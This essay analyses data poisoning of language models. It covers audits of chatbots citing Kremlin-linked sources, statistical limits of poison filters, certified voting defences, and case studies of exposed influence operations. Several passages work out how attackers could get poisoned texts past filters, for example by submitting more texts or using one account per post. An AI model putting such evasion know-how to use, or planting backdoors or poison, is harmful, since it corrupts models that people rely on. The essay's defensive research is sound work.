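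Most of the false answers remain unexplained, however. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never linked to a Pravda site. Its answers might have come from other web pages, fabrication, or training data. The researchers could not determine which, because every chatbot could search the web and they did not repeat the questions with search switched off.

### Russian sources in Russian answers

Later studies looked beyond the Pravda network to Russian state sources in general. In September 2025, Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) put four questions containing Kremlin messages to five free chatbots. Four of the chatbots referred to Russian-funded outlets or sites that spread Kremlin narratives, but the test produced only 20 answers, too few to estimate a reliable rate. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages and found that almost a fifth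 of the answers cited sources it attributed to the Russian state.

The largest study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), is a report from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga that appeared on 17 November 2026. It analysed 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and Google's AI Overviews about that year's Latvian parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian.

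The researchers mainly blame how the assistants choose pages. If someone had been flooding the web to sway the vote, the share of hostile sources should have risen as the election approached, but it did not. A comparison with the 2026 Swedish election gave a similar result in Russian, at 20.9%, although Latvia's Russian-language media made the problem worse in Latvia. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the hostile citations. Nearly all the rest came from openly Russian state media and institutions, which the assistants rarely identified as such.

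The flat trend is good evidence against a burst of planted pages just before the vote. It does little to rule out a slow campaign that started years earlier, or to show what the models had learned in training, since the study measured which sources the assistants cited. The answers were also generally factual, so those that cited a hostile source did not usually repeat a false claim.

Two of the findings seem to conflict with the earlier studies, but the differences can probably be explained. According to Ridl, the language of the question made only a marginal difference in ISD's test. But ISD tested English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, not Russian, where Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found the problem. They also found hostile sources most often on well-documented subjects, which a shortage of reliable pages can't explain. Alyukov and colleagues were mainly counting links to Pravda,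 an obscure set of sites that may appear only when little else is available. A large state news agency publishes on everything, so a search in Russian can easily return its pages.

### Seventy percent of answers to chosen questions

In October 2026, the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that tracks disinformation, published much more alarming figures. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of another 128.

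The researchers based these questions on known data voids, using claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote. One asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened. Because the researchers chose questions likely to cause failures, the 70% failure rate is far higher than ordinary users would see.

GDI also counted answers that repeated a claim with a warning attached. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. These were about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's, which are fairer figures to compare with the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found. The remaining gap could come from the questions, the models or the scoring.

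Answers to the same question also varied. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and the responses ranged from saying there was no evidence of a Russian takeover to stating it as settled fact. An audit that asks each question once could easily record an answer that isn't typical of the model.

GDI came close to testing where the claims came from when it gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. The list cut the number of answers with those sites in the search results from 30 of 34 to 1, but the number of answers agreeing with the claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. If the excluded sites had been the only source, agreement should have dropped. Claude may have found the same claims on other sites or learned some of them in training, but 34 answers are too few to support a firm conclusion. Training is an unlikely explanation for the newest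 claims, because the Volnoye story dates from July 2026 and Mistral was repeating it in August.

### What would show that training was the cause

Even campaigns that openly target training have had no measured effect on a deployed model. When Poison Fountain launched in January 2026, Landymore (2026) noted in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that AI companies might filter its faulty code out of their data. The later searches of Common Crawl showed that some of Poison Fountain's material gets collected, but they did not show that any commercial model learned from it.

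A convincing test would begin with a claim that nobody had made before the campaign. Testers would turn search off and ask two versions of a model the same questions, one with training data that ends before the campaign and one with data that ends well after it. If only the later version repeats the claim, it probably learned the claim in training.

It can be hard to make sure that a chatbot's search is off. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so an answer without links may still come from a web page. Testers can run a downloadable model on a computer with no internet connection, but with a closed model they have to trust the developer's settings. Leaving search on could hide an effect of training. A commenter on Schneier on Security, who had planted a claim much as the hot-dog reporter did, said that retrieved text took precedence over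 what the model had learned.

Testers also need to allow for lucky guesses. Suppose researchers invent 40 harmless facts, each with a specific answer, and post a random 20 of them. The later model gets five right, and all five are among those posted. If posting had made no difference, the chance of this would be

C(20, 5) / C(40, 5) = 15,504 / 658,008 ≈ 2.4%

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Yes-or-no questions would work less well, because models often agree with whatever a question implies.

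A shifted preference is much harder to detect than an invented fact. In the Citroën experiment, the lowest poison rate shifted the largest model's preference by 11 points. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, testers would need about 300 independent answers from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift. They would need more than 7,000 from each to have the same chance of detecting the 2.3 points left after fine-tuning. Because developers change many other things between versions, testers would also have to ask about similar, unpromoted brands for comparison.

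The rabies story would now make a poor test because journalists wrote about it widely, so a later model could learn the claim, or learn that it was a hoax, from news reports. The r/PoisonAI posts that no journalist quoted would work better, and anyone could check for their claims in models with training data from after the summer of 2026. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

Planting new claims on real websites is ethically problematic. Testers could avoid most of the harm by posting innocuous made-up claims on their own pages, but this would show little about forums. A developer could get stronger evidence without posting anything by finding the suspicious posts in its training data and training two small models, one with the posts and one without. Outsiders can do this only with an open corpus recent enough to include the posts. Olmo 3's web data ends in 2024, a year before r/PoisonAI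 existed.

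## Why a few hundred documents are statistically hard to find

A developer has to find the suspicious posts before training one model with them and one without. Suppose there are 250 poisoned texts among 260 million documents, or about 260 billion tokens at a thousand tokens per document. This hypothetical case is only an illustration, since real filters and campaigns are messier.

### Millions of false alarms

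Suppose a filter catches 90% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It removes 225 poisoned texts and about 2.6 million clean ones, so only one removal in about 11,600 is correct.

Catching more of the poison would hardly change that ratio. Even if a filter caught all of it at the same false positive rate, only one in 10,400 removed texts would be poison. For half the removals to be correct, the filter would have to flag fewer than one clean text in a million. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same point about software that detects computer break-ins. When break-ins are rare, the false alarm rate is what limits the software's usefulness.

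How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged texts. Deleting them all removes 1% of the corpus, which is little compared with the 85% or so of documents that the Olmo developers' first set of rules dropped. However, the deleted texts might be mostly useful ones, such as sincere product reviews. Investigating the flagged texts is much harder, because one person spending a minute on each would need more than 20 years of full-time work to read them.

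### What a filter costs the attacker

A filter with 90% recall leaves only 25 of the 250 poisoned texts. To get 250 past it, the attacker has to write ten times as many:

texts to write = texts needed / (1 − recall)

To get 250 texts past the filter, an attacker must submit 1,250 at 80% recall, 2,500 at 90% and 25,000 at 99%, so the last few points of recall add the most work.

A spammer with a template can produce ten times as many texts for almost nothing. Human writers cost more, but perhaps less than one would expect. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) uses press reports on Russian operations to estimate wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 short posts an hour, with an average cost of $0.44 a post. At that price, the filter raises the wage bill from $110 to $1,100, a trivial sum for a government.

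The cost grows once we include the posts that never reach the corpus. If about one well-placed comment in ten gets in, and the filter then removes 90% of those, the group has to post about 26,000 texts to end up with 250. Writing them would take 1,000 to 5,200 hours and about $11,000 in wages, or several times more for 200-word reviews. The campaign would also no longer be low-volume, so the group would need more accounts, and Musser notes that maintaining false accounts can cost some operations more than writing the posts. More activity also gives a forum's operator more chances to notice the accounts acting together.

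Language models weaken this defence. Musser estimated that having people review a model's drafts could cut writing costs by up to 70%. The tenfold increase also assumes that the filter misses texts at random. If it consistently misses one style, writers who discover that style can get all their texts through without having to write more.

### Weak clues that add up

A clue too weak to condemn one text can be strong evidence when many texts by the same author share it. The standard way to combine clues is Bayes' rule:

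odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the clue is to appear in a campaign text than in ordinary writing. In the example, the odds that a randomly chosen text is poisoned start at about 1 to 1,040,000. If the text contains a clue that is three times as likely in a campaign, the odds improve to about 1 to 347,000, which is still too low to act on.

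Now suppose that 20 texts share an author and all have the feature. If the clues are independent, their ratios multiply to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If the author started with the same odds as a single text, the odds are now about 3,400 to 1 that the author belongs to the campaign. Thirteen such texts would make this more likely than not. Texts without the feature lower the odds, so the developer has to include them too.

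Links between texts also help the filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Suppose every account posts the same number of texts, and the developer acts on an account only when the filter flags all of its texts.

| Posts per account | Campaign accounts | Campaign accounts caught | Innocent accounts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 225 | 2,600,000 |
| 2 | 125 | 101 | 13,000 |
| 3 | 83 | 61 | 87 |
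| 4 | 62 | 41 | fewer than 1 |

With four posts per account, the same filter's flags go from almost always wrong to almost always right. The filter catches a smaller share of the campaign, about 66%, because one missed post is enough to clear an account.

However, one person's posts are not independent. Someone who sincerely loves a kettle will sound like an advertiser every time, and a filter that misjudges one post by a non-native speaker may misjudge all of that speaker's posts. If only one innocent account in 10,000 consistently looks suspicious, the last row would contain about 6,500 innocent accounts. In the extreme case, where all 20 clues have the same innocent explanation, they count as only one clue, and the ratio is 3 instead of 3.5 billion.

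### When nobody knows who wrote what

The developer may also not know which texts belong together, for example because the group uses each account only once. Searching for the most suspicious set of 20 texts doesn't solve this. There are about 10¹⁵⁰ ways to choose 20 texts from 260 million. If one ordinary text in ten has the suspicious feature, any 20 of those 26 million texts look just as suspicious as the campaign's.

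The search is manageable when the accounts are known. The likelihood ratio averages 1 over ordinary writing, so by Markov's inequality the chance that an innocent group reaches a ratio of L is at most 1/L. If the clues are independent, thirteen million accounts with 20 posts each should produce at most about 0.004 innocent accounts that reach a ratio of 3.5 billion. This bound depends on grouping posts by something other than the suspicion itself, such as an account name or a shared link.

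Even without links, a developer might be able to tell that a campaign exists without learning which texts belong to it. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, developed a test for this from an idea by the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's story, a young researcher runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. The test compares the number of items above a cut-off with the number that chance would put there:

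HC = √N × (share above the cut-off − α) / √(α(1 − α))

N is the number of texts, and α is the share of clean texts that should exceed the cut-off. The test tries many cut-offs and keeps the highest score.

At the filter's usual cut-off, the campaign adds about 220 texts to the 2.6 million already flagged, for a test score of only 0.14. A much stricter cut-off works better. Suppose the filter's scores for clean texts follow a bell curve, and those for poisoned texts follow the same curve shifted up by 3.6 standard deviations, which reproduces the 90% and 1% figures. A cut-off 5.5 standard deviations above the clean average should then flag about 5 clean texts and about 7 poisoned ones, raising the test's score to 3.3. That is borderline, because *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) reports 5% thresholds close to this in simulations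 with smaller collections.

Their theory also implies that, with 250 poisoned texts in 260 million, the shift must be at least about 2.9 standard deviations before any test can reliably tell that a campaign exists. Finding the texts requires a larger shift, about 4.9 standard deviations for a filter to catch half of them with only one false alarm for each correct catch.

I doubt this test would work well on web text. It depends on knowing how often clean text actually gets a score that in theory occurs once in 50 million texts, and Donoho and Jin note that even gene data often depart from the theoretical curve. On the web, most of the highest scores would probably go to text written by sincere fans and ordinary advertisers.

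Sorting texts by subject is more promising. If the corpus is divided into 10,000 subjects of 26,000 texts each and the whole campaign falls in one of them, the filter should flag about 260 texts in a clean subject, give or take 16, and about 480 in the poisoned one. That difference would stand out even after checking all 10,000 subjects. But false positive rates vary between subjects, and if the rate is 2% for product reviews, a clean set would produce 520 flags. An attacker planting a backdoor can also spread the texts over unrelated subjects, so that no single count stands out.

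### What robust statistics can promise

Robust statistics asks how much damage bad data can do if nobody manages to remove it. The usual model mixes an honest source of data, P, with a fraction ε that the attacker controls, Q:

data = (1 − ε)P + εQ

Halder and colleagues applied this model to pretraining. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2019) explains that an error of about ε is unavoidable if nothing links one data point to another. More data does not reduce this error. Suppose that honest buyers are evenly split between Citroën and Renault, and that 2% of the opinions in a sample are planted praise for Citroën. The sample shows 51% support for Citroën, just as it would if no opinions were planted and 51% of buyers preferred it.

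For the 250 texts, ε (the poisoned fraction) is about one in a million across the whole corpus, but it is 100% among texts about the invented Harrow kettle. No statistical method can recover an honest opinion of the kettle, because nobody has written one.

A common way to limit bad data is to reduce the influence of extreme examples. Halder and colleagues show in a simplified model that a strict limit on influence reduces the poison's effect but also discards information from rare, legitimate examples. A language model trained with such a limit might lose much of its information about obscure subjects.

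Defenders can reduce the error an attacker causes if they know which data points share a source. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, studied data that arrives in batches of k samples, each batch from one source, with a fraction ε of the sources malicious. If the honest sources all draw from the same distribution, the unavoidable error shrinks from about ε to about ε/√k, so 100 samples per source reduce it tenfold. A source that favours Citroën in all 100 samples stands out, even though each sample looks normal alone. To avoid detection, a malicious source can favour Citroën only slightly more often than honest sources do.

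The earlier algorithms were slow, but Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, found one that runs in a fraction of a second. On simulated data, it did nearly as well as a method given a list of the bad batches.

Knowing which source each text came from helps less on the web, because honest people disagree. Qiao and Valiant prove that no method can guarantee an error below 2η + ε/√(2k), where η is how far an honest source may differ from the overall distribution and k is the number of texts from each source. The advantage of knowing the sources is much smaller when η is large, and it disappears when each source supplies only one text (k = 1).

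### Making models vote

A certified defence proves that a limited number of poisoned examples could not change a particular answer, however an attacker chose them. Levine and Feizi (2020) present one in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of many parts, a separate model trains on each part, and the models vote on every answer.

One poisoned example can affect only one part, and so only one vote. At worst, it takes a vote from the winning answer and gives it to the runner-up, closing the gap between them by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, then, ignoring ties, the answer is safe against

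ρ = (n₁ − n₂)/2 poisoned examples, rounded down.

Even if all the models agree, they can tolerate at most half as many poisoned examples as there are models. Tolerating 250 therefore takes about 500 models, or 1,250 if 70% choose the winner and 30% the runner-up.

Each extra model leaves less data for the others. Levine and Feizi tested the method on three sets of small images: MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (50,000 photos) and GTSRB (about 39,000 German traffic signs). The table shows how many poisoned images the vote could tolerate while still classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

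| Images | Models | Poisoned images tolerated | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| Digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| Photos | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| Photos | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| Photos | 1,000 | none | 44.5% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |

For the photos and traffic signs, adding models made the guarantee worse because each one had learned too little. The same problem would arise with language models. Splitting 260 billion tokens into 500 parts leaves 520 million for each model, enough for about 26 million parameters by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Each model would be less than half the size of the smallest one Graf and colleagues trained, and the developer would have to run all 500 for every answer.

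*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that if a model needs n clean examples to learn something, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. The paper proves this for several simple problems. If the conjecture holds generally, voting is already close to the best possible defence, apart from a constant factor, and the way to improve it is to find models that learn from fewer examples.

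The conjecture also suggests why obscure subjects are easiest to poison. Suppose a model needs ten mentions of a fact to learn it. If one document in a thousand mentions the fact, n is 10,000, and a corpus of 260 million documents could tolerate about 26,000 poisoned ones. If only one in a million mentions it, the corpus could tolerate about 26. The formula gives only the order of magnitude, but the two results differ by a factor of 1,000.

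### Cheaper ways to vote

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) needs far fewer models, but its guarantee holds only against an attacker who changes the labels on existing examples, not one who posts new texts.

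In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) made it practical to use 500 voters for language models by splitting only the fine-tuning data. They divided 50,000 examples of an agent choosing software tools into 500 sets of 100, and trained a small add-on for the same 1-billion-parameter model on each set. For the median test request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples to change the chosen tool.

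The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. Setup took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 because the models had to run one after another. Training only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but it cut the guarantee to 163 examples and the accuracy to 54%.

All 500 voters share one pretrained model, so this guarantee does not cover poison in the pretraining data, which could change every vote at once. Free text is also harder to protect than a choice of tool, because changing one word can change everything after it. With 20 models trained on people's preferences between answers, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee only the first six to eight tokens of an average answer against a single poisoned example.

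It's less clear how far the guarantees cover backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) argues that voting protects against them too, as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data. Ghitu and Wicker, however, list triggered backdoors as an open problem.

Voting may work much better in practice than its guarantees, which are calculated as if one poisoned text could take over a whole model. In the gibberish experiment, even 100 were not enough. Splitting that corpus into three parts would put about 83 of the 250 poisoned documents in each, fewer than the 100 that failed. Nobody seems to have tried this in pretraining, and each model would train on only a third of the data. But when Ghitu and Wicker tested a real attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, a vote among 20 models cut the highest success rate from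 48.9% to 5.7%.

*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes one model on each source of data, such as each contractor, and has the models write new training examples together. In the simplest version, each possible next token gets the lowest probability any model gives it, and the probabilities are then rescaled to total 1. A habit that only one source teaches therefore tends to disappear. The developer then trains a single new model on these examples, which avoids running many models for every answer.

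In one test, two sources both taught a model to end its answers with a joke, but each also taught it a different unwanted opening word. The final model kept the jokes and largely dropped the opening words. This method is not guaranteed to work, and it requires that more sources teach the useful behaviour than teach any unwanted one. If a campaign has posted on every forum the developer uses, all the sources may teach the poisoned behaviour too.

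Its main advantage is that it counts sources instead of texts, so a bad source can poison everything it supplies and still be outvoted. The same idea could reduce the number of models the certified vote needs. If the developer assigned texts to models by account, 250 posts from ten accounts could affect at most ten votes, and the vote would need about 20 models to tolerate them instead of 500. A better filter would have to remove 96% of the posts to achieve the same reduction. Linking the posts can therefore help more than judging each one more accurately, unless the group opens a new account for every post.

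## How influence operations staffed by people were exposed

At least one influence operation (an organised, covert effort to sway public opinion) opened a new account for almost every post. Researchers call it Secondary Infektion, and its Russian operators posted for more than five years before anyone publicly identified them. The press reported on Russia's best-known troll farm within weeks, because a job applicant wrote about it online. The first lead in both cases came from something other than reading the posts.

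### A troll farm with a production quota

The Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg employed people to write pro-Kremlin comments under false names. Its owners registered it on 26 July 2013. According to *The Russians Who Exposed Russia’s Trolls*, by DFRLab (the digital forensics team of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank), three pieces of writing exposed the agency in August and September of that year. The first was a social media post by Natalya Lvova, who had answered an advertisement for an "internet operator" and found a team whose members each wrote about 100 political comments a day.

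More insiders came forward. Global Voices (2015) reported that a local journalist had obtained internal documents and an interview with a former employee. By then the agency had more than 400 staff. Marat Burkhard, who worked there for two months, gave RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, a detailed account that included the quota of 135 comments per 12-hour shift, each at least 200 characters long.

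Burkhard's department worked in teams of three on the discussion forums of Russian towns. One writer played a "villain" who criticised the government, and two colleagues argued back, one with a link and the other with a picture. A visitor to any one forum would have seen an ordinary argument. A typical assignment covered 35 forums, or about 105 comments on one subject.

Someone who compared the forums might also have noticed repeated keywords. Each assignment came with a handful of search keywords, which the writers had to use without changing their endings. Russian words normally change their endings according to their role in the sentence, so the rule made the prose awkward and left identical strings in comments that people had written separately. By then, though, people who had been inside the agency had already told the press about it.

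Even after the agency's existence was known, some of its accounts remained undetected. Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory's U.S. operations* (2017) reports that up to 90 people worked on its US desk at the peak of the 2016 election campaign. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter suspended 118 of its accounts and communities in August and September 2017, four years after Lvova's post.

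### How long it takes to write 2,500 texts

Other former employees described similar workloads. One told RFE/RL about writing up to 120 comments in an 11-hour shift. SPYSCAPE's *Inside Russia’s Notorious ‘Internet Research Agency’ Troll Farm* gives Lyudmila Savchuk's quota as 15 posts and 150 to 200 comments.

These figures are mostly for short comments. Burkhard's quota works out to at least 27,000 characters a shift. A 200-word review in English has roughly 1,200 characters, so the same amount of typing would produce about 22 reviews.

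| Kind of text | Texts per shift | Shifts for 250 | Shifts for 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short comments, Lvova's figure | 100 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Short comments, Burkhard's quota | 135 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 200-word reviews, same amount of typing | 22 | 11 | 114 |
| Longer posts, Savchuk's quota | 15 | 17 | 167 |

The last row is too pessimistic, since Savchuk had to write at least 150 comments in the same shift.

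Burkhard earned 45,000 roubles a month and worked two days on, two days off. At the exchange rate RFE/RL used, that is about $52 a shift, or 39 cents a comment, close to Musser's average of 44 cents. On these numbers, 2,500 comments cost about $1,000 in wages and 2,500 reviews about $6,000.

A group that picks its pages well might need to write about 2,600 comments to get 250 of them into a training corpus. Burkhard's department of twenty people could have written that many in one shift, and even a marketing firm could afford that much labour.

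However, the quotas measure only how much people typed, and Burkhard described the results as nonsense that real people probably didn't read. Thinking of 2,500 different reasons to recommend a kettle would take longer, and opening and maintaining the accounts would also add time.

### A leaked inbox and a list from a court

China's government also has people post comments as if they were ordinary citizens. The public calls them the "50c party", after a rumour that they earn half a yuan per post. In December 2014, an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted 43,757 posts from the archive for *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*. They could be sure the posts were written for the government because the writers had emailed copies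 to the office to claim credit.

Almost all the writers were government employees, spread over more than 200 offices. The propaganda office wrote 9,159 of the posts. The other offices averaged about 170 each over 21 months, so any one of them would have looked like a low-volume campaign, though the district's offices together posted far more.

King and colleagues searched for signs of automation and concluded that a person had written each post. But the posts came in bursts. More than 18,000 appeared around a festival in April 2013, and 1,100 followed riots in Xinjiang that summer. At 5.30 pm on the day of the second burst, the district sent round examples of popular posts about the riots. By 8 pm it was reporting hundreds of new posts to the city government, mostly on cheerful subjects such as local economic development.

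The archive also shows that people are bad at guessing which posts are paid propaganda. King and colleagues examined 128 posts by users accused of belonging to the 50c party. About 65% of those posts taunted foreign countries or argued about politics, while none of the 200 posts sampled from the leak did. Roughly 80% of the leaked posts were patriotic cheerleading, compared with 5% of the posts by accused users, who included a comedian and a former chief economist of the World Bank. A developer who asked reviewers to pick out paid propaganda by eye might well delete sincere arguments and keep the propaganda.

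Agents of South Korea's National Intelligence Service posed as ordinary citizens online before the presidential election of December 2012. A tip to the opposition party exposed the operation days before the vote, and court proceedings later produced a list of 1,008 Twitter accounts. Keller and colleagues used the list in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (2020), which argues that investigators should look for traces of people acting as a group instead of for single accounts that behave like bots. This is easier when investigators already have a list of accounts, as Keller and colleagues did.

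### One account for every post

Secondary Infektion is the closest known match to a low-volume, human-written campaign. *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, Francois and colleagues, 2020), a report from the network analysis company Graphika, documented at least 2,500 items in seven languages on more than 300 websites. The items date from January 2014 to early 2020, so the operators published little more than one a day on average. A typical item presented a forged letter or screenshot as proof of a diplomatic scandal. Ukraine was the most frequent target.

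At first the operators ran some long-running personas. The most prolific, nicknamed the Blue Man after a tinted profile picture, published at least 226 posts in Russian. In mid-2016 the operators abandoned most of these personas. Graphika's *Early Experiments with Personas* suggests that they may have decided building an audience was not worth the greater risk of detection.

After that, the operators used most accounts only once. One Reddit account published its only story less than 14 minutes after its creation. Another account, on a German forum about China, was active for seven minutes in total. The operators also used proxy servers and internet phone numbers to hide where they were.

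This secrecy meant that every new account started with no followers, so almost none of the stories attracted any attention. That would matter much less to someone trying to poison training data, since a crawler can collect a page that nobody has shared or liked.

Facebook exposed the operation in May 2019, more than five years after the first known post, when its security team found 16 accounts and traced them to Russia using technical evidence. Starting from those accounts, DFRLab's *Operation Secondary Infektion* (2019) uncovered activity in nine languages on over 30 platforms. That October, in their one big success, the operators leaked apparently genuine documents about US–UK trade talks, which Britain's opposition leader then presented during an election campaign. In December, Reddit attributed the leak to the same operation and named 61 accounts. Graphika's team collected its 2,500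 items between November 2019 and May 2020.

Most accounts posted only once, so the researchers could not find the next story by reading through an account's history. Instead, they looked for several features together, including the choice of websites. In August 2018, for example, the same English story appeared on the blogging site Medium, a British student forum and a forum about the Pakistani civil service. Posting on any one of these sites was unremarkable, but as far as Nimmo and colleagues knew, nobody else was using that combination at the time.

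The forgeries also helped expose the operation. If a letter supposedly from a US senator appeared nowhere online except in these posts, the people posting it had probably forged it. The writing also contained mistakes typical of Russian speakers, such as "Why the truth is concealed?" Nimmo and colleagues treated these mistakes as supporting evidence but not as enough for attribution on their own, since many innocent people write English that way.

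Four early Twitter accounts, some of them supposedly run by people in the United States or central Europe, also posted mainly from Monday to Friday during Moscow office hours. Investigators need many posts by one author to see such a pattern, so when each account posts only once, they must first link the accounts in some other way.

The operators also often reused their own text. In June 2018 they posted the same English article on six sites, mostly under variants of one name, and then added Spanish and Ukrainian translations. The number of distinct texts was therefore well below 2,500, and duplicate removal would probably have reduced the six English pages to one. A group that wrote every post from scratch would have kept more of its text in the corpus and given investigators no exact phrases to search for.

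Some websites interfered with the operation without knowing it existed. Many Reddit forums automatically rejected the posts because the accounts were new and had no approval from other users. Elsewhere, readers mocked the stories or correctly called them the work of Russian trolls, but a correct guess about one post did not lead anyone to the other 2,500.

Graphika's *UK Trade Leaks & Secondary Infektion* allows a rough estimate of how much DFRLab, the first outside investigator, missed. Of the 61 accounts Reddit identified, two had spread the trade documents and 13 had apparently existed only to vote for those posts. Of the other 46, eight (17%) had spread stories that DFRLab had already exposed, and 38 were new. If Reddit searched independently, DFRLab had found roughly 17% of the operation on Reddit. Reddit may have used DFRLab's findings as leads, though, which would inflate the overlap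 and mean the true share was lower.

Nimmo and colleagues expect that some items will never be found, partly because websites had already deleted them as spam. They also did not establish which Russian organisation was responsible.

### Writers from outside

Language mistakes disappear when native speakers do the writing. In 2020, people linked to the Internet Research Agency ran Peace Data, a news website whose fake editors commissioned articles from real freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for. Facebook removed 13 accounts and two pages connected with the site that September, after a tip from the FBI. An article written in good faith by a real journalist contains nothing that identifies the sponsor.

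TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation* describes a more recent operation, a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026. Its website carried stolen academic work under the wrong authors' names, and its operators used ChatGPT to promote the site on social media and reply to comments. One public clue to their origin was that the site mistranslated Germany's "traffic light coalition" as the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for traffic light in Russian and several related languages.

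Using ChatGPT saved the operators the cost of writers, but it gave OpenAI a record of their instructions. They had asked ChatGPT to remove signs that they were working in Russian and had requested reports in Russian on their pages' performance. A group that ran an open model on its own computers would leave no such record with a company.

### Which clues were in the posts

| Operation | What first exposed it | Clues in the public posts |
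|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency | A job applicant and reporters | Keywords with unchanged endings |
| Zhanggong's commenters | Leaked emails | Bursts of posts on one subject |
| South Korea's intelligence service | A tip, then a court case | Accounts acting together |
| Secondary Infektion | Facebook's technical evidence | Copied text, repeated sets of sites, forgeries, language mistakes |
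| Peace Data | A tip from the FBI | None in the articles themselves |
| International Burke Institute | OpenAI's investigation of ChatGPT accounts | A mistranslation, misattributed papers |

Even in the last column, most of the clues require comparing many posts. Only the forgeries, the language mistakes and the Burke Institute's slips could show up in a single text, and of these only a forgery is good evidence of deception.

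The public clues were most useful after investigators had a first lead. Once Facebook had identified 16 accounts, outsiders could find thousands of related items without access to Facebook's records. Like those outsiders, a model developer has the text and the web address, and perhaps a username and a date, but not the phone numbers, network addresses or private emails that provided the first lead in most of these cases. It should therefore be better at tracing the rest of a known campaign than at discovering a new one. Graphika published its database of Secondary Infektion articles, so a developer could search a corpus for those texts and similar ones.

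Insiders are much less likely to expose a small campaign than a large one. Suppose each person involved has a 1% chance of talking to the press in a given year, independently of the others. With 400 staff, the chance that at least one talks is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%, but with two people it is about 2%. At the agency's quotas, two people could write 250 comments in a day and then post them over several months.

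### The operations nobody caught

All of these operations were caught, and they were probably larger and clumsier than the ones that escaped. *Manufactured Divisiveness* (Ferrara, 2026) warns that findings from seven government-attributed Twitter campaigns apply only to detected campaigns. Those seven produced 25 million tweets from 8,275 accounts, or about 3,000 per account, so the average account alone published as much as a whole low-volume campaign might. The smallest had 11 accounts and still produced more than 26,000 tweets.

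Searches that begin with known accounts have the same problem. In *Cross-National Information Attacks*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) started from 70 accounts named by a South Korean security institute, which had posted an average of 5,091 comments each. They gathered 112 million news comments from those accounts, people connected to them, and people who had commented on the same articles. Their software then flagged 23,998 accounts as suspicious. But a comment could count as troll content only if its author appeared to be abroad, judging partly by a location marker based on the network address. This method would miss a domestic group, or a foreign one that disguised both its location and its language.

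Case reports can't show how often a given clue would catch an operation. If every exposed operation contained language mistakes, that could mean most operations make them, or that only the ones that make them get caught. A better test is to take an operation that was exposed for a reason unrelated to its texts, such as a leak, and check whether the clue was there.

Zhanggong's archive comes closest, because it contained whatever posts the workers had reported, conspicuous or not. It confirmed that they posted in bursts and contradicted the common belief that they started arguments. But the workers were officials in a single district who followed government schedules, and of the posts whose site is known, over half were on government websites. They had little reason to hide the way a foreign troll farm would. No comparable archive exists for two or three people who wrote 250 texts about one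 subject. The lack of a known case could mean that nobody has tried it, or that nobody has been caught.

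## Tests of which detection signals survive varied content

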